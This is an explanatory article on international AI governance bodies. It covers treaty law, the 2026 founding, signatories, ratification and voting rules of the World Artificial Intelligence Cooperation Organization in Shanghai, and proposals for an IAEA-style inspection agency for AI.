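# International bodies for AI governance: the World AI Cooperation Organization and proposals for an IAEA for AI

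## What is an international AI governance body, and what can one do?

An international AI governance body is an organization through which governments deal jointly with artificial intelligence. They may use it to study the technology, discuss it, agree on rules, help poorer members obtain it, or check what other members are doing with it. Few organizations do all of this. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, President Xi Jinping described it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, the world's developing countries. Others want an agency with inspectors, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes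 peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A government gives up much more by admitting inspectors to the buildings where its companies develop AI than by accepting a training course.

### What counts as an intergovernmental organization

*International Authority* (Hooghe et al., 2017) defines an international organization as a formal organization for collective decision making that has at least three member states, a written contract between them, a continuous purpose, and a permanent staff. The G8 summits do not qualify because they had no independent secretariat. Nor does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), because the book classes it with temporary commissions. The World Trade Organization qualifies, but its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, does not, because it had neither a standing assembly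 nor an executive.

Most organizations that qualify have a similar set of organs. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), a chapter of the same book, describes an assembly of all members, a smaller executive that carries out the assembly's decisions, a secretariat of international civil servants, and a body that settles disputes. Founders leave out the dispute settlement body more often than the others. Of 76 organizations in the book's dataset, 27 had no independent dispute settlement in 2010.

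### How a treaty creates one

States create an intergovernmental organization by treaty, whatever title they put on the document. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that "agreement", "convention" and "charter" can all refer to a treaty, meaning a written agreement between states, under international law, by which they intend to create rights and duties.

Delegates first negotiate a treaty's text, then adopt it, which fixes its form and content. At a conference called for the purpose, adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

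Governments then sign the treaty, but many treaties also require ratification. In those cases, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing does not establish a state's consent to the treaty's obligations. The state shows that it is willing to continue and takes on one duty, which is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A newspaper may therefore report that a country has "joined" an organization on the day its minister signs, even though the country still has almost no legal obligations to it.

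Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Between signing and ratifying, a government can seek approval at home, often from a parliament, and pass any laws the treaty requires. Some states whose constitutions do not require the head of state to ratify use "acceptance" or "approval" instead, with the same legal effect. A state that did not sign may be able to join later by accession, if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree.

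Each ratifying state gives the depositary a document that records its consent. The depositary is a government or organization that the treaty names to check these documents, keep them and notify the other parties. It is usually the government of the country where the treaty was signed if there are few parties, and an international organization or the UN Secretary-General if there are many.

The number of deposits also determines when the treaty enters into force. Negotiators commonly specify how many states must consent, and sometimes add a further condition, such as that states of a certain category be among them. If the text names no date or condition, the presumption is that every negotiating state must consent. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have consented. A low threshold lets an organization start work quickly, but perhaps without the countries that matter most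 to its work. If the text requires particular countries to consent, any one of them can delay the treaty's entry into force.

### Four functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by academics and researchers at AI companies, lists eight things an international AI institution might do, from supporting safety research to controlling the inputs to AI development. Four broader functions are enough to compare actual bodies: assessing the science, giving states a forum, setting standards and building capacity, and verifying and enforcing limits.

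The IPCC is the usual model for assessing the science. It reviews published climate research and reports to governments on what researchers know and how sure they are, but it cannot order anyone to cut emissions. It has mattered despite falling outside the strict definition of an international organization, which is a reason not to make too much of the definition. Ho and colleagues take it as a precedent for a commission on advanced AI, but they worry that there is less settled research to review and that governments may politicize the results.

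A forum gives states a regular place to bargain, so they do not have to set one up when something goes wrong. One example is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) describes the IMO's main purpose as providing a venue where governments negotiate conventions and regulations. The IMO's members began with safety at sea and added the marine environment after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster of 1967.

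Setting standards means writing down how people should do something, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for aircraft and airports. A standard does little for a country that lacks the engineers or money to follow it, so the same bodies often do capacity building by providing training, technology and advice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's assistance to national health systems and the World Trade Organization's technical help for countries that want to trade. Gavi, a public-private partnership, goes further and supplies poor countries with the vaccines themselves.

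Verification means checking whether states keep an agreement, through declarations, inspections or technical means. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does it for chemical arms. An inspector can establish that a state has broken a rule, but enforcement, which means making the state stop, falls to somebody else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that verification by these two agencies has come to seem indispensable, while enforcement remains difficult when relations between states are tense. Governments are most likely to want to cheat at those times, so any plan that relies on inspectors alone has a serious weakness.

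### Which decisions bind, and who takes them

A binding norm is one that a state is legally obliged to follow, such as an obligation in a treaty that is in force and to which the state is a party. A non-binding norm expresses an aim or a recommendation, and a state that ignores it breaks no law, though it may face political consequences. States often choose non-binding norms deliberately. The United Nations Treaty Collection cites the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development as an example of a text in which governments meant only to declare aspirations. Non-binding norms can become binding over time. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding at first, but parts of it later became binding as customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states.

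Decisions inside an organization vary in the same way. Hooghe et al. call a decision binding if members cannot opt out, partially binding if one member can opt out while the decision still holds for the rest, and non-binding if compliance is voluntary or objecting members can annul it. Members can still widely ignore a fully binding decision. Hooghe et al. compare the difference between bindingness and compliance to the difference between a speed limit and the number of people who speed.

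Hooghe and Marks distinguish two ways of making decisions in an international body, which people tend to confuse. In *delegation*, member states conditionally give some authority to a body they do not run themselves, such as a secretariat or a court, and risk its staff pursuing their own agenda. In *pooling*, the states decide jointly under rules that let a majority outvote a member, so each state risks losing a vote on something it cares about.

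The Andean Community, a group of South American countries, has much delegation and little pooling. Its secretariat has the main responsibility for drafting legislation and can take member governments to the Andean Court, but members can each still veto final decisions. The IMO has little delegation and much pooling. Its 300 or so staff mainly provide secretarial support, while member states adopt regulations by simple majority. Some organizations have neither. In the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, every decision needs consensus and the secretariat has no formal role in setting the agenda.

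Across 72 organizations in 2010, Hooghe and Marks found practically no correlation between delegation and pooling (r = 0.02). Organizations with many members tended to have more of both. Those with a broad range of policies had more delegation but less pooling, which Hooghe and Marks explain by saying that governments guard their vetoes where a decision could cause trouble at home. The data cover only one year, and none of these organizations dealt mainly with AI. But if the pattern holds for AI bodies, states would be slow to accept majority votes in a body that covers every use of AI, from schools to armies, and somewhat readier to accept them in one with a narrow task.

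Voting rules can also protect powerful states. The International Monetary Fund is the clearest case in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. A member's votes depend largely on the size of its economy, and changes to the fund's founding articles need 85 per cent of all votes. Any member with more than 15 per cent can therefore block a change, and only the United States has that many. According to Forethought, states generally agree to unanimity readily but then find it hard to get anything done, while majority voting makes decisions easy but membership unattractive to powerful states. This trade-off is especially difficult for an AI body because so few countries have much of the technology.

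### The terms of the technology

Every proposal uses a few of the same technical terms. The definitions here mostly follow the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by more than 100 experts.

An AI *model* is the computer program at the core of an AI system. Developers *train* it by having it learn patterns from very large amounts of data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one today. *Compute* is short for computational resources, the chips and the supporting software and infrastructure needed to train and run models. Most of it sits in *data centres*, large collections of powerful, networked computers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step by a computer. According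 to Bengio and colleagues, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which much of the world cannot afford.

*Superintelligence* means AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet. An agency meant to stop anyone from building it would need different powers from one that helps ministries use AI they can already buy.

### Two motives

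Governments and researchers who want an international AI body have two main reasons, and they do not always hold both.

One complaint is that access to AI is unequal. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, UN News (2026) reports, and companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) on AI treats the divide as also one of capacity to influence how AI develops, so cheaper access would not settle the complaint. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the same case when he said "Every nation needs a seat at the table" at the Shanghai conference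 where WAICO's founding was announced.

The other motive is danger that crosses borders. Bengio and colleagues list cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that review and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). National law may not be enough to prevent such harm. Ho and colleagues argue that a country can regulate its own companies well and still be harmed by a model built or misused abroad. Competition makes this worse, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate lightly.

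The two motives lead to different institutions. In Ho and colleagues' mapping, spreading the benefits of AI calls for shared assessments and help with access, but not for monitoring compliance. Managing rivalry between states calls for monitoring and perhaps control of inputs such as chips. Existing bodies divide along similar lines. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements shortly before WAICO's founding. They found that the Western-led ones concentrate on rights and safety, while WAICO's proposed design puts development and access first. Their scoring subtracts one set of concerns from the other, which exaggerates the opposition between the two. An IAEA-style agency would mainly address fears of danger, while WAICO mainly addresses the demand for access. Ho and colleagues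 also suggest, more speculatively, that an institution could combine the two by offering states access to advanced AI as an inducement to accept its rules.

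## How was the World AI Cooperation Organization founded, and who has joined?

China went from a statement of principles to a signed treaty in less than three years. In October 2023, Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The initiative was a declaration of Chinese policy that no other state had to sign. China called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and supported discussions within the United Nations framework on an international institution to govern the technology.

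WAICO stands outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Chinese business publication Caixin. António Guterres nevertheless called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative when he spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, Xinhua reported. Much of the public information about the founding comes from Xinhua, Chinese government offices or Russian state media, which are good sources for dates and signatures but weaker ones for how warmly other countries responded.

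### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, formally proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He suggested Shanghai as the likely seat. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Xinhua, ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries and a UN under-secretary-general took part in the conference. China also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan there.

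Li left most of the design open. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had not yet published the details of a charter.

Belarus was an early supporter. Its foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, backed the idea at the UN Security Council in September 2025 and called it "extremely necessary", according to SB News' *Development under control*, an article from Belarus's state press.

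Xi presented the proposal on 1 November 2025 in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and Japan. He said he hoped the organization would supply "public goods" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had raised the plan at a multilateral summit. At least five APEC members, including China, have since signed.

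According to a summary by Caixin Global, the WAICO project gained speed after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. Zambia later became one of the first signatories. On 17 June 2026, the Chinese government held a press conference on a white paper about global governance, and Xinhua reported that preparations for WAICO were intensifying and that all parties were welcome to join.

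AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing, so people outside the negotiations could not tell who would join. In a speech the year before, Belarus had endorsed the organization without committing to join.

### The signing on 16 July 2026

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next World AI Conference opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

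Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, and Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Ethiopia and Uzbekistan sent their ministers responsible for technology.

Official accounts differ on who signed for Russia, though the difference has no legal effect. The Chinese ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to the Russian president. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, names Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development. *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, also names Shadaev and quotes the government order that instructed the digital ministry to sign. That order makes it much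 more likely that Shadaev signed.

Guterres's presence at the ceremony lent it some of the UN's standing, but did not make WAICO a UN body or commit any UN member to the organization.

Xi announced the organization's establishment when he opened the conference the next day. Official representatives of 102 "countries and international organizations" attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). That figure counts countries and organizations together, so the share of governments present that signed can't be calculated from it.

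### The signatories

Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July. On 31 July, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin received representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam for a group signing, and the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives these names. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats already posted to China signed for the other six.

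| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Middle East | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, and three other Southeast Asian states | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
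| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Most of the names in the July 16 column come from The Asset, an Asian financial magazine. It counts five members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, among the first signatories, including Indonesia and Laos. The Chinese ministry's account of the ceremony does not name the other three. AsiaOne, drawing on Reuters, counted ten African and twelve Asian countries. Adding the three European and four Latin American countries gives the full 29.

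Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed, including Brunei and Vietnam. Turkmenistan is the only Central Asian state not among the named signatories. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists six RCC members among the first 29 signatories: Belarus, Russia and the other four Central Asian states.

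The July signatures total 37. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members but named none of them, so the 38th remains unidentified. The count includes countries that signed after 16 July, so a founding member did not necessarily take part in the first ceremony. Some reports give an outdated number. On 19 November, *Правительство РФ одобрило создание международной организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav, still gave the founders as Russia, China and 27 others.

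Thirty-eight states are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. That is a respectable start for a new organization, but it hardly supports the word "global" in Xinhua's headline about the founding. WAICO's signatories include US adversaries Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa.

### Ratification and legal status

Officials and journalists have referred to WAICO's "members" since July, which was legally premature. China and Russia both took a second step after signing, which shows that, for them at least, signing alone did not confer membership.

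China's approval came on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision. Beijing Daily published the text released by Xinhua in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had taken the lead in ratifying the agreement, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

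Russia followed on 18 November, when its government published a decree, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, accepting the agreement. Acceptance amounts to ratification. According to Kazakov (2026), *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, a report for the state broadcaster's news site, the decree also requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests that China's government is the agreement's depositary.

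At least two of the 38 founding members have therefore consented to be bound. The Chinese decision approves the text without repeating its terms, and the reports of the Russian decree don't mention how many ratifications the agreement needs. Neither government announced that the agreement had entered into force. WAICO could exist in law almost at once if the agreement requires only two or three ratifications, but if it sets no condition, WAICO may have to wait for every negotiating state to consent, which could take years.

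Guo's words also suggest that the organization was unfinished. Three days after China's ratification, he was still talking about the process of setting WAICO up and China's intention to bring it into operation. Soon after the July ceremony, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, had noted in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the founders were still settling its leadership and governance.

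The number and speed of ratifications by the other 36 governments will be a better measure of support than the signatures were, because signing at a well-attended ceremony requires almost nothing of a government.

### Who has stayed out

The 37 countries that signed in July include no members of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, or of the European Union, although two signatories, Serbia and Georgia, are formally candidates to join the EU. Five of the 19 countries in the G20 have signed: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. The 14 that have not signed include the United States, Japan, Germany, India, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and South Korea.

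These absences matter more in AI than they would in most fields because the United States and China hold nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. WAICO's other signatories share the remaining tenth with Europe, Japan, India and everyone else. China is almost the only signatory that builds the most advanced AI, though WAICO is much more representative of countries that want to use AI built elsewhere.

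The United States objects to heavy regulation, which it says would stifle breakthroughs. It made that case at a UN meeting the week before the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays Reuters's reporting. Governments do not have to explain why they did not sign a treaty, so the most useful evidence of the other non-signatories' reasons is what they have joined instead.

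Many of the governments that have not signed WAICO's agreement belong to an American initiative on AI and supply chain security. The Asset lists Australia, the European Union, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the initiative's members. Kazakhstan has joined the initiative and also signed WAICO's agreement, so the two groups are not mutually exclusive, and membership in the American initiative cannot be the whole reason why the others have not signed.

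Rich countries may also see little benefit in joining WAICO. TNW reports that analysts describe it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which is tied to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Governments that already have AI laws, AI companies and seats in those forums may have little need for WAICO's training courses.

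That explanation does not work for India. It is a developing country with a large technology industry, and it belongs to the BRICS group alongside Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, all of which have signed. Rivalry with China is the obvious possible explanation. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in the magazine India's World, presents the founding as China's move from competitor to "aspiring architect" of the global AI order. That is the magazine's interpretation, not a statement of Indian policy, but a government that shared it would have good reason not to join.

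### What the members want

Most of the signatories' public statements give little detail. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes the Ethiopian technology ministry as saying that membership reflects a "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, which is general enough to fit almost any technology agreement. Uzbekistan is a little more specific. It expects membership to speed up its adoption of advanced technology and expertise and to help it become a regional leader in AI, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

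Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. He also argued that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics. Hosting the office would give Kazakhstan a standing role in the organization and some advantage over Uzbekistan, which also has regional ambitions.

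Tokayev's government is seeking much the same things from Washington. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who signed WAICO's agreement, also signed a joint statement there on an AI Opportunity Partnership. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* lists its subjects as private investment, access to compute, data centres, critical minerals and light, "pro-innovation" regulation. This is sensible policy for a country between the two powers, but it also means that China should not assume Kazakhstan took its side by signing the WAICO agreement.

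Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, expressed the wish for access most plainly. At the Shanghai conference, he called for practical results such as broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Indonesia's choice of its chief economic minister as signatory may reflect the same wish, but it is weak evidence.

Russia and Belarus put more emphasis on the contest with the West. Rossiyskaya Gazeta describes the organization's official purpose as preventing a digital inequality that the race to develop AI could worsen. Kazakov notes that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, has called AI an additional field of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. In Belarus, Ryzhenkov accused the West of wanting a monopoly on advanced AI and warned about its spread in warfare. SB News also complains about American limits on chip sales to China and a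 temporary US ban, in June 2026, on foreigners' use of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models. Whatever its politics, a government with no leading AI company of its own could conclude from that ban that it can suddenly lose access to another country's models.

President Aleksandr Lukashenko has said that Belarus refuses to "blindly copy foreign technologies and rules of the game", yet his government expects WAICO to harmonize technical standards. Many of those standards are likely to be Chinese, because China hosts the organization and is by far the strongest AI developer among its members. Belarus's communications minister, Kirill Zalessky, partly answers this concern by presenting membership as a chance to help shape the international agenda. How much influence Belarus will have depends on how WAICO makes decisions.

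China says WAICO's purpose is to serve others. Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. At the July conference, Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He made these pledges on behalf of China, which can keep them whether or not WAICO legally exists.

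Caixin Global sees another purpose, an ambition to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure. The two purposes are compatible, because a ministry whose engineers have trained on Chinese systems is more likely to buy them later and to find Chinese standards convenient. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had already been "making inroads" with Southeast Asian countries through capacity building, and that it portrays itself as the advocate of those left behind in the AI race. Seven ASEAN members signed within about two weeks, so the approach seems to be working there.

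## What may WAICO do, and what norms could it set?

WAICO's founding agreement gives it wide aims but little power over its members. Governments can use it to train officials, match buyers of AI with suppliers, share open software and agree on common standards. The known provisions include no inspectors or penalties, so WAICO's norms will spread only if governments and companies find them useful.

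China's legislature approved the agreement in a decision that did not include its text, and official summaries give little more than the agreement's aims. Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law in Greece, gives a much fuller account, going through the agreement article by article.

### Purposes and functions

Article 2 sets out four purposes for WAICO. Its members are to develop and apply AI with people at the centre and make it available to all; expand international cooperation and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI; narrow the gap in access to AI technology and services; and deal with AI's risks together while promoting safe and ethical systems.

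Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds a principle, "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". Chinese diplomats have long used this formula, including for the Belt and Road. Guo Jiakun repeated it when he spoke about WAICO in November, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The formula doesn't commit anyone to anything specific, though it suggests a preference for slow agreement over pressure.

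Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes the spread of AI in warfare that Belarus's foreign minister warned about. Civilian and military AI will be hard to separate, because an army can use the same translation or image-recognition model as a hospital.

The same article lists six functions, which correspond to three announced areas of work. The first is capacity building. The second combines policy dialogue with practical exchange. Members are to match supply and demand, coordinate their strategies, rules and standards, work together on research, and develop an open-source ecosystem, in which developers publish software for others to use and change. The third is support for the UN's role. WAICO is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework" and cooperate with other international organizations.

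Matching supply and demand is the most concrete of these tasks. A health ministry in one member state could describe a tool it needs for reading X-rays, and a company or university in another could offer one. China would probably provide much of the supply.

The work on standards could matter more in the long run. RCC, the group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists "harmonizing technical standards" and "ensuring interoperability" among WAICO's main functions. Interoperability means that systems from different makers can work together, so that a hospital's records software can pass data to another company's diagnostic model. Magliveras uses weaker verbs, writing that WAICO is to "align and coordinate" standards and "promote" interoperability. WAICO could promote interoperability with little more than a committee and a budget, but ensuring it would require some authority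 over what companies sell.

Although risk is among the four purposes, none of the six functions deals specifically with it. Magliveras describes no duty to report accidents, share the results of safety tests or warn other members about a dangerous model. The Council could still take up such matters under the heading of rules and standards. CEIAS argues that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. A country does need skilled engineers to test the models it buys, but training engineers in Lesotho doesn't address the risk from a developer in China or the United States who builds something dangerous.

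### The Council and its voting rules

Article 5 gives WAICO two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, so it lacks the separate executive and dispute settlement body that international organizations commonly have. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a technical committee on medical AI, for example, without amending the treaty.

The Council makes the decisions and elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras found no further detail on the chairperson's powers and presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will cover them. If the chair has few powers, the Secretariat's staff in Shanghai will probably have more influence over what the Council discusses, because they will work year-round.

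Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all member states are present. Members must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table shows how many votes this requires, assuming one vote per state and no abstentions.

| Member states | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass with only a quorum present | Votes to pass with everyone present |
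|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras rounds down and gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organization of 29 and one vote for an organization of three. But 13 votes are less than two-thirds when 20 members vote, and when two members vote, both must agree. Fewer votes would be enough only if some members present abstained, since organizations usually leave abstentions out of the count.

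China and Russia could still control WAICO's early decisions. Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China has ratified it and Russia has accepted it, so only one more government is needed. If others were slow to follow, China and Russia alone would form a quorum and a two-thirds majority, and could settle the rules of procedure and the first budget over the third member's objection. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. Later members could change the rules only if they had enough votes.

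China would have no veto in a Council of 38. Eighteen members, fewer than half, could pass a decision at a poorly attended session, and 13 could block one at a full session. A group of African and Southeast Asian members could in principle defeat a Chinese proposal, but they may be reluctant to if China is paying for their training and supplying their software.

The agreement thus provides for pooling, which is a little surprising, since Hooghe and Marks found less pooling in organizations that cover a broad range of policies. The most likely explanation is that a government gives up little if it is outvoted on a recommendation.

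### Money, membership and withdrawal

Members will pay annual contributions under Article 9. The Council will set these on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for postal services, and may consider each country's level of development and capacity to pay. The UPU has ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. Magliveras sees no obvious reason why the negotiators chose this model, but it would let Lesotho, for example, pay much less than China.

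WAICO may also take money from companies, individuals, international organizations and governments, provided the Council approves it and it does not distort WAICO's purposes or functions. Magliveras supposes that "governments" here means those outside WAICO. Another source of funds is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which presumably allows WAICO to charge for services.

These terms could let a supplier buy influence legally. Suppose a Chinese AI company offered to pay for a training programme in which officials learn on the company's own models. Training officials is one of WAICO's functions, so the Council could reasonably conclude that the gift distorts nothing, but the company would still gain future customers. If the Council wants WAICO to be neutral between suppliers, it will have to require neutrality in the financial regulations.

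Article 10 opens membership to all states, subject to the Council's approval. Magliveras notes that the article sets no criteria. An applicant does not need an AI law or a safety-testing laboratory. This will help WAICO grow quickly, but WAICO also loses leverage, since a government that badly wants to join may accept demands that it would resist as a member.

A member that is outvoted can leave under Article 17, but it must give at least one year's written notice. It must still meet the obligations it took on as a member, such as paying what it owes to the budget.

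### Could it bind, inspect or punish?

The official assurance to governments is that membership brings no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. This leaves open which constraints are necessary and who would decide. If the question came to the Council, two-thirds of the members voting could settle it. The assurance is best read as a political promise about how China intends to run the organization, and it will matter most to governments that worry about rules written abroad.

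The Council can make some binding decisions about WAICO itself, such as approving budgets, donations and new members. It is less clear whether it can bind members in how they regulate AI at home. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could produce legally binding norms ("hard law"), and that these could take the form of principles and guidelines without a new treaty.

That seems optimistic, because an international organization has only the powers its members give it, and WAICO's functions on rules and standards are to align, coordinate and build consensus. A government that rejected a supposedly binding guideline would have a good argument that it never gave the Council that power. Members could avoid this problem by using WAICO to negotiate a separate treaty. China's assurance makes such a treaty less likely, at least one that places real limits on AI development.

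WAICO's design is even less suited to inspection. Inspections would require members to declare their data centres or their most advanced models, admit outside inspectors and accept rules to protect commercial secrets. The main obligation Magliveras discusses is financial. He describes no article on any of these requirements, nor any sanction for a member that ignores a WAICO standard.

After China proposed WAICO in 2025, a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, outlined a stronger, treaty-based version, citing the IAEA as a precedent. It would have had authority to harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance, and would have helped countries obtain technology. The functions agreed by the governments that signed in Shanghai include cooperation on standards and wider access to technology, but no power to monitor compliance.

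### What the norms would probably contain

The best guide to future WAICO norms is the 13-point plan that China released in July 2025, at the conference where Li Qiang proposed the organization. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text. The plan is not binding. WAICO's members have not adopted it as their programme and may want changes, but many of its themes reappear in the founding agreement.

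Sovereignty is one of the plan's basic principles, and China asks that international cooperation also respect each state's level of development. Joining WAICO would appeal to governments because they would keep deciding for themselves which uses of AI to allow. The same principle protects governments that use AI for surveillance or censorship, because other members would have no agreed basis for objecting. A WAICO norm on facial recognition, for example, would more likely cover accuracy and data security than whether police should use it on crowds.

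On access, the plan describes AI as an "international public good". It calls for more data centres, computing power, networks and clean electricity, and for helping the Global South build and use them. It also supports open-source communities across borders, fewer technical barriers, and wider sharing of data within the law. Most developing countries could easily endorse all of this. Computing power is the expensive part, and the plan does not specify how much anyone must provide.

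The safety proposals in China's plan are more substantial than the founding agreement's one stated purpose on risk. China calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and management that varies with the level of risk. It also wants countries to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses, and it supports research to make AI systems easier to interpret. Many Western specialists would agree with this list. However, the plan doesn't specify an amount of compute above which a developer must test a model, or a test result that should stop a release, so a company could support every safety point without changing its next training run.

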